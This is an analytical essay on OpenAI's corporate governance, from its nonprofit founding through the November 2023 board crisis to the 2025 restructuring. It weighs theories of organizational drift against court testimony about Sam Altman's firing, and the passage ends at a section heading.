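# OpenAI's governance from the 2023 board crisis to the 2025 restructuring: did its safety constraints drift?

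## What was OpenAI's original structure meant to prevent?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a charity. Since 2019 it has consisted mainly of a nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc., and a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit's board. This structure was meant to make a business racing to build a powerful and possibly dangerous technology answer to people who did not profit from it. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors then left. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit form with a stated social purpose, and the nonprofit stayed in control. Critics say the limits on commercial pressure slowly weakened over these years. OpenAI says its mission has not changed. Judging these claims requires knowing what the limits were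 just before the firing.

### Why a charity

The founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and they worried about who would build it first. Google's DeepMind was the leading laboratory in 2015, and Altman wrote in an email that year that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the same email he suggested a nonprofit, so that the technology would belong to the world, with startup-like pay for the people building it. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, reproduces the email. OpenAI's founding announcement (2015) named Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, reported $1 billion in pledges and gave the aim as "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders".

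Under US law, a nonprofit corporation has no owners, so it has no shareholders to elect the board or demand a profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that a nonprofit's directors have the same duties of care and loyalty as other corporate directors, but owe them to the charity's purpose. The directors also may not take a share of the earnings, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*.

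Enforcement is weak because usually only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue when directors neglect the charity's purpose. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, does not let donors sue. The public, which the charity exists to benefit, cannot sue either, so the attorney general acts on its behalf. For OpenAI, this role falls to the attorneys general of Delaware and of California, where the charity holds its assets.

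OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation referred to funding AI research and to technology that would "benefit the public". The articles that Not for Private Gain quoted a decade later state its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Under that wording, building AGI is only a means, and the board could in principle serve the purpose by letting someone else build it.

Even without shareholders, OpenAI had to settle who would decide what humanity needed. Altman proposed early on that five people, including himself and Musk, decide in unclear cases, according to court filings cited in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025). Fan and Nguyen doubt that the founders had the expertise for this, and note that Altman admitted having "very little" experience with nonprofits.

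### The 2019 change

The charity soon ran short of money. OpenAI says it received only about $130 million of the $1 billion pledged, according to The Economist's *Non-profit motives*. Research was also becoming more expensive. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California's attorney general that GPT-3, its 2020 language model, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. The letter also says the board had recognized by 2018 that donations would not cover the cost of research.

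In March 2019 the board created a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, which the nonprofit ran as general partner. Investors and employees became limited partners, with a claim on profits but no control. The nonprofit transferred certain assets to the partnership in exchange for a stake, priced using an independent valuation. Most of the staff moved to the partnership.

The partnership was unusual because it limited investors' returns. OpenAI (2019) announced that first-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment would otherwise have returned $5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit the remaining $4 billion.

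The 100-fold cap did not apply to every investor, though writers often assume it did. *Amoral Drift* multiplies Microsoft's $13 billion by 100 to get a ceiling of $1.3 trillion. But Microsoft, which first invested in July 2019, was not part of the first round (Fortune, 2019), and OpenAI negotiated later caps investor by investor. By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. The Economist reported that, under a rule change in place by November 2023, the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate it would double about every four years.

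The paperwork for investors opened with a large purple box warning that the duty to the mission came before any duty to make a profit. Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain* quotes the operating agreement, which said the company "may never make a profit" and could put all its cash back into research. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes the advice to treat an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

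### What each constraint was to stop

In May 2023 Altman described each safeguard to the US Congress. The safeguards addressed different dangers, and some were much stronger than others.

Control by the nonprofit's board was the broadest safeguard. The board could dismiss the company's own leaders if they became the problem. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," Altman told Bloomberg in June 2023, as Guest and Meaker (2023) recall in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. A majority of directors could also add or remove directors, and no outside body had a vote. The Economist described the board as "answerable only to itself".

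That much power is safe only if the people who hold it want the right things, so the 2019 rules limited directors' financial stakes in the company. A director with a stake might have to choose between delaying a product and getting richer. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time, and an executive without equity did not count toward that minority. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts to investors.

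The profit cap was partly a way of sharing wealth, but OpenAI also presented it as a safety measure. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued that without a cap it would have an incentive "to attempt to capture value without bound" and might release something catastrophically dangerous to do it. Once investors have received their maximum, further profit brings them nothing, so they have no financial reason to press for a risky release.

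Below the cap, though, their incentive is the same as in any other company. A cap of 100 times the original investment takes effect only if that investment becomes one of the most profitable in history. TechCrunch reported in 2019 that some people already thought the structure was "limited" in name only. The cap addressed the temptation of near-infinite profit but did little about ordinary commercial pressure.

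Another safeguard concerned who would own AGI. Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI, and the nonprofit's board decided when the company had reached that point. A system that the board declared to be AGI would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", according to OpenAI's 2023 website, as quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI’s board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023). This was meant to stop one large corporation from acquiring AGI simply because it had funded the earlier work. The nonprofit could then have chosen not to sell the system at all.

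OpenAI's contract with Microsoft seems to have given the board less discretion over declaring AGI than OpenAI's website described. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the two companies, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, a total of about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) presents this report alongside OpenAI's public wording. A system can be very dangerous well before it can earn $100 billion. If the report is right, Microsoft could have used the contract's definition to dispute a board declaration of AGI based on the Charter's definition. The AGI clause lapsed in April 2026.

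In its Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, OpenAI also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise was meant to prevent a race in the final stage of development, in which several laboratories cut safety work because each feared that the others would.

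It is hard to say how much the promise constrained anyone. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their financial interests. But OpenAI would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to building AGI, and the Charter leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". The principles that OpenAI issued in April 2026 leave out the promise (Euronews, 2026).

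### Two kinds of director

The company is now a public benefit corporation (PBC), a form that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, was already using in 2023. A PBC can pay its shareholders without limit. Delaware law requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

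Suppose a new model would earn a great deal of money but carries a risk that nobody can measure well. A nonprofit director must decide whether releasing it serves the charity's purpose, and may count the revenue only to the extent that it helps achieve that purpose. A director of a public benefit corporation may also treat the shareholders' gain as a reason in itself to release the model. The law does not specify how much weight that gain should get, and courts will not second-guess a balance that directors struck with care and without a conflict of interest.

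The two also differ in who can sue their directors. An attorney general can take a charity's directors to court on the public's behalf. Only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors over how they balance profit against public benefit, and only those with at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, as *Amoral Drift* notes. *Not for Private Gain* concludes that the people able to sue are mostly those who would like more profit. PBC directors are still free to put safety first, but the law gives the public no way to make them do so.

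### Who held the power in 2023, and who did the work

By November 2023 the nonprofit's board was down to six people. Three of them ran the company: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University.

In March 2019, OpenAI's board had eight directors, five of them from outside the company. Several senior members had since left, often citing conflicts of interest, according to BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that the board "remains majority independent". Six months later, executives held three of the six seats. Dismissing Altman required four votes, so the three outside directors needed the support of another executive.

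Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, which is odd for a startup's largest backer, since investors in young companies normally insist on board seats, as Fan and Nguyen point out. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, a significant part of it as cloud computing rather than cash. It also built the customized supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models. Formally, none of this gave Microsoft any authority over OpenAI. Brockman had told Fortune in 2019 that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license its technology, and Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, reported that Microsoft still had no power to tell OpenAI what to do.

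Others thought the formal position was irrelevant. In the week of the firing, Marcus, in *No one person should be trusted here*, quoted a journalist's view that the structure had been "basically a time bomb" ever since OpenAI turned to a single corporation for most of its cash and computing. That view had the benefit of hindsight, but OpenAI had announced both the partnership and its need for billions of dollars in 2019, so anyone could have foreseen the dependence.

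The workforce had also changed. When the structure was created, OpenAI LP had about 100 employees and said it was concentrating on research, "not commercial products". By late 2023 the company had about 700 employees, a reported value of $80 billion and more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users. Many employees held equity, which the founders had offered to compete for scarce researchers. *Amoral Drift* uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who have a large interest in future profits but whom rules aimed at shareholders do not restrain.

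The directors without a stake were on the board because they had nothing to gain, but this also meant they had little to withhold. The three outsiders supplied neither the capital nor the labour. Every employee had signed papers accepting that the mission came first, but those papers did not oblige anyone to stay if the board acted on that principle.

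## What would count as drift in a company's governance?

If OpenAI's limits weakened slowly, they drifted, and "drift" has a fairly exact meaning in the study of industrial accidents. That meaning goes back to Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who first designed control systems for hazardous plants. Accident records soon led him to study the people running the equipment, then their managers, and finally the lawmakers above them.

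Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, studied court reports on disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. He found that the organizations involved had moved steadily toward an accident while trying to keep costs down in a competitive business. He thought accident reviews missed this pattern when they blamed human error, as they do in 70 to 80 percent of cases.

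### Three boundaries

Rasmussen pictured work as moving around inside a space with three edges, beyond which the company goes broke, the workload becomes more than people will bear, or the work is no longer safe.

Within these boundaries, people have a good deal of freedom, because no instruction settles every detail of a job. They try things out, and Rasmussen compared these small variations to the random motion of molecules in a gas. But managers push to lower costs, which moves work away from bankruptcy, and workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures also move work toward the safety boundary. If nobody can undo the step that crosses it, the result may be an accident.

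Drift can happen without anyone being reckless. In the Zeebrugge case, a shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely exceeded their load limits, and passenger managers let too many people on board. Operations managers moved the ship to a port with a different berth and rushed the crew. Each was saving money or time in their own part of the business. None could see the whole operation, and the safety of each shortcut depended on the shortcuts others were taking.

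Layers of protection can hide drift. When a plant has several overlapping defences, breaching one has no visible effect, so people may not notice, and the defences decay for as long as cost pressure dominates. Eventually a normal variation in somebody's behaviour sets off an accident. Rasmussen added that if that variation had not triggered the accident, something else would have. OpenAI's 2019 structure also had layers: the board's control, the limits on directors' stakes, the profit cap, the AGI clause and the Charter. Any one of them could have lapsed without an immediate visible effect.

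Safety campaigns push the other way, but in Rasmussen's account they work only while they continue. Extra safety margin does not help much either, because people adapt and use it up. He put more hope in making the boundary visible and letting people learn to work near it.

That is hard to do for AI. Rasmussen sorted hazards by how people find out where the boundary lies. For common workplace injuries, they can count the accidents. For air crashes and hotel fires, they learn from the latest disaster. A reactor meltdown is too rare and too terrible for either method, so engineers rely on a predictive model of how one would unfold and check the defences against it. The catastrophes that OpenAI's founders feared are in the same category as a meltdown, but nobody has a comparably tested model of them. An outsider therefore can't measure how close an AI company is to the boundary, and has to look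 instead at the constraints meant to keep the company from crossing it.

### Who holds the work back

Rasmussen describes several levels of control that hold work back. Governments pass laws, regulators and industry associations turn the laws into rules, companies turn the rules into policy, managers turn policy into plans, and staff act on the plans. Information travels back up through work logs, incident reports, safety reviews and eventually public opinion. Each level is under its own pressures, and the levels change at different speeds, with technology changing fastest, management more slowly, and law slowest.

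At OpenAI the hazardous work is training and releasing models. Researchers and engineers do this work, executives direct them, and the attorneys general and legislators are at the top of the hierarchy. The nonprofit's board fits awkwardly into this hierarchy because it does something like a regulator's job from inside the organization and depends on the executives it oversees for most of what it knows.

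Rasmussen asked whether each person on the ladder has the right objectives, knows the actual state of affairs, is competent to act on it, and will act and pay for the defences. He wrote of information that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

Drift can happen in two ways on this ladder. The work can move toward danger while everyone above it keeps the same powers, or the people above can lose control over it while the work continues as before for a time. Rasmussen's shipping example is the second kind. In the depressed market of the 1980s, competition neutralized the insurers and national authorities that were meant to keep ships safe, and shipowners gained influence over the societies that classify vessels.

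OpenAI's safety practice would change if, for example, it tested models for less time or released them on weaker evidence. Its safety constraints would change if the board became less able or less willing to stop a release. Either can happen without the other. A strong board might approve quicker testing because the tests had improved, and testing might increase under a weak board because customers insisted on it. The argument about OpenAI's governance is mainly about the constraints, and practice matters as evidence of whether they had any effect.

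Drift is easy to allege after the fact. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an online teaching text, quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's warning that departures from procedure may be as common before good outcomes as before accidents. Investigators who look for broken rules after an accident will find them and be tempted to call them causes. Erik Hollnagel thinks the usual movement is a "drift to success", in which people gradually learn to handle situations the rules did not cover. Rasmussen noted that nobody follows rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by following them exactly. So a list of promises that OpenAI dropped does not establish much, because some of them may have been bad rules.

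### Why companies shed social aims

Economists and lawyers also have a version of this idea. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, called it "amoral drift" and explained how it could happen even to a company whose shareholders have consciences.

Suppose a company can make $100 cleanly, or $150 while doing $60 of damage to outsiders. The clean choice is better for society, since $150 minus $60 is only $90. Shareholders who give the damage more than five-sixths of its full weight would vote for the clean choice. Now a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the company and announces that anyone who holds out will have to sell later at $110. A small shareholder knows that their own decision will almost certainly not settle the outcome. If the bid succeeds, selling now brings $120 instead of $110. If it fails, the shareholder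 has still sold at $120 and can buy back in at $100. So everyone sells, including people who would have voted against the bidder's plans, and the bidder makes $30 by running the company for the $150. Directors who expect such a bid may make the harmful choice first, to keep their jobs.

There is no opposite pressure, because a public-spirited buyer would have to pay $150 for the dirty company and, after cleaning it up, would own one worth $100.

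Hart and Zingales concede that this kind of takeover has become difficult in the United States, partly because common defences now force the bidder to win a vote. They think drift still happens, even without a bidder, because many directors believe the law obliges them to maximize shareholder value, a belief Hart and Zingales consider mistaken.

As a charity, OpenAI's nonprofit had no shares for such a bidder to buy, so it was safe from this kind of takeover. It also resembled one of the remedies that Hart and Zingales consider, an entrenched board of like-minded people who choose their own successors. They thought this worked well in charitable foundations, which mostly decide who gets money, but less well in companies, where it also protects incompetent managers.

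Hart and Zingales raise a further problem that closely fits AI companies. If a rival has already chosen the dirty technology, a company that stays clean may lose the market and leave the rival to do more damage. If it goes dirty too, it would make money and might do less harm than the rival. Altman made a version of this case in 2015, when he argued for building AGI before Google did. Hart and Zingales leave open whether the company should go dirty.

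*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reaches the same conclusion as this theory but blames a different group. Startups are short of cash and banks seldom lend to them, so they pay people in shares. An engineer who earns only a salary has reason to want a stable employer, because a failed gamble by the company means losing the job and a successful one brings little extra. A supplier waiting for payment is in the same position. Shares in the company's future profits give both of them a reason to favor gambling, which makes them "superstakeholders". The value of their shares can grow quickly. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in a year.

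Unlike ordinary shareholders, superstakeholders can also stop the company from working. The chapter quotes Altman telling an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed". Rules that keep investors away from the board do not limit this power.

Employees and Microsoft clearly had the leverage to defeat the board. It is much less certain that they used it for the sake of profit, and *Amoral Drift* admits that it "can only speculate" about November 2023. Employees might have threatened to leave out of loyalty to Altman, or because their colleagues were doing so, but for the board the leverage was the problem whatever the motive.

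The chapter's remedies are not very encouraging. A company could tie share awards to its safety record, but awards typically pay out after three years, and some dangers would surface later. The board would also be judging that record, even if it had drifted itself. A company could raise money through bonds that it doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals, but few investors would buy them.

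Control by a foundation does not seem hopeless in itself. Foundation-controlled companies are more common in Europe, and the research that *Amoral Drift* reviews finds them relatively profitable. It also suggests that some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep the profit motive from taking over.

### When guardians do too much

The theories so far concern the risk that the people guarding a mission will give way. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, accept that this can happen but focus more on the opposite danger. Directors who choose their own successors, whom investors cannot remove, and who have no financial incentive to pursue the mission well may harm investors and damage the mission too. The paper calls this combination "double trouble".

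Few companies have both outside investors and a controlling body whose mission conflicts sharply with making money. Bosch and Patagonia answer to mission-driven owners but have no outside investors. Hershey and Novo Nordisk have outside investors, but the missions of the bodies that control them are closely aligned with making money. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with a sharp conflict built in from the start: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

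When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an unusual board, in which nine of the eleven directors would choose one another. The board would protect the brand's integrity and social mission, while Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. By the board's account, it even persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory in 2008.

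In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, at its board's insistence and over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. At least half a dozen US states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever soon lost almost $10 billion in market value, though it also reported disappointing financial results in that period. The board's attempt to stop the sales ended up making them permanent, because in June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit with the Israeli licensee by giving it everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there.

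Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors who fired Altman nearly wiped out the investors, but then Altman returned and several safety-minded researchers left. Fried and Reiter doubt that either meltdown would have happened if the directors had answered to people with money at risk.

The Ben & Jerry's case can also support the older complaint that guardians are too weak. Unilever had kept the assets and the management, and it used them to bypass the board. After Unilever spun off the business in 2025, the new parent imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit, which removed the chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct, and they went to court over it in early 2026. Nobody was supposed to be able to remove these directors, but they were gone within weeks once an owner was willing to be sued.

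So a weak board can still overreach, because with few smaller powers to use, it may use its one large power badly. The main disagreement is over the remedy. Fried and Reiter would make guardians more answerable to investors, but on the superstakeholder argument that would complete the drift. Two meltdowns are not much to generalize from, and Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether society is better off with guardians like OpenAI's.

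Anthropic has tried a compromise. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares that let it elect a majority of the company's directors. But a supermajority of stockholders can shut the trust down and remove the directors it chose, according to Fried and Reiter's May 2026 summary of their argument. They call this a "kill switch". Its full terms were not public when they wrote. They expect it to deter guardians from rash acts, and they accept the drawback that guardians who know investors can dismiss them are more likely to do too little.

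OpenAI's investors have no such switch. Fried and Reiter think the 2025 restructuring left the guardians about as powerful as before, which they consider a risk. Their assessment counts against the claim that the nonprofit lost its formal power, especially since they would have preferred to see that power reduced.

### The tests

Put together, these arguments suggest five things to look for in OpenAI's record since 2023.

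1. Steady pressure in one direction. Drift needs a slope, such as a continuing need for capital, a race with rivals, or staff whose wealth depends on growth. Changes that came from a personal quarrel, or that pointed different ways in different years, would not fit.

2. Steps that each looked defensible when someone took them. This separates drift from a plan to reach a fixed goal in slices too thin for opponents to notice. From outside the two can look identical, which is why private messages and sworn testimony are worth so much here. A sudden lurch does not rule drift out, because tightly connected organizations sometimes use up all their slack at once. But a lurch with nothing gradual before or after it is something else.

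3. A loss in the constraints themselves. The board's legal powers are the easiest part to check, and perhaps the least informative. It also needs independence from the people it oversees, reliable information, staff and money of its own, and the willingness to act when acting is expensive. A board could keep every legal power and lose all of these.

4. A matching change in safety practice. The timing should fit, and there should be some sign that a stronger board would have prevented the change. If rivals with quite different governance cut the same corners in the same months, competition is the likelier cause.

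5. Weak corrections. Organizations often tighten up after a scare, and regulators sometimes step in. What counts is whether the tightening lasts once it begins to cost money, and whether anyone outside the company can insist on it.

Whether OpenAI's safety constraints drifted depends partly on the starting point. The constraints in place in autumn 2023, when executives already held half the board's seats, are a fairer baseline than the promises of 2015, because almost any later arrangement looks like decline compared with those promises.

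### Other explanations

Even if OpenAI's constraints did change, drift may be the wrong name for what happened.

The constraints may have become stronger. In 2023 the board answered to almost nobody, and the company could rewrite much of the structure in private. The October 2025 settlement put duties in writing and gave two attorneys general a role in upholding them. Anyone who takes this view should be able to point to a case where the new terms made the company give something up.

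The changes may instead have been an open renegotiation. OpenAI needed more money than its structure could attract, said so, and bargained with investors and public officials over new terms. A deal that the parties announce and sign is not drift in Rasmussen's sense, because drift happens without anyone deciding on it. This explanation fits the restructuring best. It is weaker for changes that nobody announced, or for a bargain that one side was in no position to refuse.

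A simpler explanation is that Altman won a single power struggle. Fried and Reiter allow that the directors may have fired him for reasons unrelated to safety, perhaps just because they did not like him. If this explanation is right, most of the loss of safety constraints should have happened over a few days in November 2023, with little weakening or strengthening afterwards.

The remaining possibility, and the hardest to tell apart from drift, is that the constraints never worked and the firing only revealed this. *Amoral Drift* suggests that OpenAI may have drifted a long way before the board acted, which would put the decline between 2019 and 2023 and leave few working constraints to lose afterwards. Telling the two apart requires a case in which the board used its powers against the company's strongest interests and the outcome was public. The only clear case before 2026 was the 2023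 firing, which lasted five days.

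## Why did the board fail to remove Sam Altman in November 2023?

The directors had the legal power to fire Altman. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director by written consent, without warning or a meeting. On Thursday, November 16, 2023, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). By the following Tuesday, the board had agreed to take him back.

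### Five days

Altman learned he was being fired on a video call around noon on Friday, five to ten minutes before it took effect. The directors also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president and board chair, from the board. Brockman and three senior researchers quit within hours. Microsoft had almost no warning.

The board wrote in a public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications", but gave no example. An internal memo that Axios obtained ruled out "malfeasance", which must have made the firing harder to understand. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that he never got a more specific reason, and GeekWire quotes him calling the board's handling of the firing "amateur city".

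By Saturday, investors were working to bring Altman back. The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to reinstate him and resign, but then let a deadline pass. The directors also had a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* from October 2025, Sutskever says he was "very unhappy" about the idea and thought the other directors were "a lot more supportive". Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner denies she made the call happen and denies that the others supported a merger. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

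On Sunday Altman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. Murati, who had been interim chief executive for two days, planned to rehire him. That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. It also gave a slightly fuller explanation for firing Altman, saying his lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". Early on Monday Altman texted Murati to ask which way things were going, and she replied that they were "directionally very bad".

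On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there, and Nadella offered to hire everyone else at OpenAI. Nadella later testified that Microsoft had estimated that matching their pay and shares would cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar (2026). That is almost twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI.

The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The count later rose above 750, according to Field. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed and publicly apologized for his part in the firing.

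Even after Sutskever signed the employees' letter, the three outside directors could have refused to reinstate Altman. With Altman and Brockman gone, they held a majority of the four-member board. Instead, they agreed to a deal on Tuesday, November 21. Three of the four directors who had approved the firing resigned, as Courthouse News notes, and D'Angelo stayed with two new members. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

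Throughout the crisis, OpenAI had a sale of employee shares pending, which the investment firm Thrive Capital was to lead at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The Information reported that Altman's firing had put the sale at risk, and Bloomberg reported that Thrive was among those seeking his return. The sale could continue once he was back.

### The case against Altman

Much of the directors' case against Altman became public through sworn testimony in Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never had to decide whether Altman had been honest.

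The witnesses had their own interests. Murati had started another AI company. Sutskever estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, which makes it more striking that he stood by a document so damaging to its chief executive.

That document was a 52-page memo. On its first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Sutskever testified that he had been talking to the three outside directors about Altman, and that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. He said the action he had thought appropriate was "Termination". He sent the memo only to the outside directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he expected that if Altman heard about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also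 wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but thought it impossible until the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Then several directors left in quick succession. Sutskever believed the earlier, larger board would never have fired Altman, even though it had a majority of outsiders and was therefore the stronger check on him by the usual test of board independence. The board could use its power to dismiss the chief executive, which Altman had called important in a June 2023 interview, only because of some unrelated resignations.

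The memo was weaker as evidence than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She also supplied a claim that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. She had heard this from Brad Lightcap, another executive, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't ask Brockman about a claim that an earlier employer had in effect fired Brockman. "It didn't occur to me," he said. The memo suggested people the directors might want to talk to, but Sutskever recalled no discussion with the directors about doing so.

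Toner gave much the same reasons as Sutskever. In video testimony, she described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight (Newsday, 2026). McCauley spoke of repeated crises "stemming from Sam's behavior" and said executives had begun to copy his dishonesty (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Murati testified that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that this created chaos among the executives. But she also said she had wanted him to stay, and had pressed the board to justify his removal more fully, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her complaints dated back to at least September 2022, when she wrote a list of them that apparently went to Altman himself. It included the "constant panic"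 around projects and a goal of $100 million in revenue that he wanted to reach no matter how.

Altman told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, as Wang (2026) reports in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He called the firing an "incredible betrayal". Intent to deceive is hard to prove from screenshots, and a chief executive who tells each listener what they want to hear may not think of it as lying. The directors' complaint, though, was that they could not rely on what he told them, whatever his reasons.

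### Disputed safety reviews

Some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety directly. Before 2023, OpenAI and its board had few formal procedures for checking new products, and witnesses described several occasions when people bypassed these procedures or left the board out.

Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she now works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. But Toner had already complained in 2024 that Altman kept the release from the board. She also said then that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

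The most serious allegation involves GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced eleven days before the firing. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Futurism reports that when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

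McCauley gave the court the same account of GPT-4 Turbo. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that she tied it to a launch in India, but that detail may belong to a separate complaint that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without going through OpenAI's safety review.

There is fairly direct evidence that Altman made a false statement about GPT-4 Turbo's safety review, since Murati says he made it to her. The evidence about what happened to the review is much weaker and does not establish that the model skipped it. Musk's lawyer said that it had, but Sutskever, who had cited the episode in his memo as an example of lying, conceded that he did not know whether the model went through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. "But back then, I thought I knew it," he said. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported.

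David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, argued that if the lawyer's facts were right, the board could not accept Altman's conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion assumed the disputed facts, but the principle seems correct, because a board has not overseen a release if it finds out only by luck that the release was harmless.

### The WilmerHale review

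A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on December 8, 2023. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

The lawyers traced the firing to a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman. They found that worries about "product safety or security" were not behind the decision, and neither were worries about how fast OpenAI was moving, its finances or what it had told investors and customers. The directors believed they were solving a management problem and did not expect to destabilize the company. They acted quickly, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

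WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" in firing Altman, and also that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This means the board did not have to fire him, but it doesn't settle whether the board had good reason to. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, went further and took the finding to mean that the board should not have fired him. The new board then used its own judgment and kept him.

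OpenAI published only the summary. Gerut pointed out at the time that it did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that no written report had ever come out, though many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the incoming directors heard the details in oral briefings, but someone involved disputed that.

Without the full findings, outsiders cannot tell how the lawyers assessed the GPT-4 Turbo allegation, or whether they would have counted a false statement about a safety review as a concern about "product safety". They could reasonably have treated it as a matter of trust instead. The committee also answered to a board installed under the deal to bring Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of the two new directors, but that he had been too far from the investigation to judge its integrity. The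 review is good evidence that the directors were not reacting to one dangerous product, but it cannot settle whether their distrust had to do with safety.

### Did money defeat the board?

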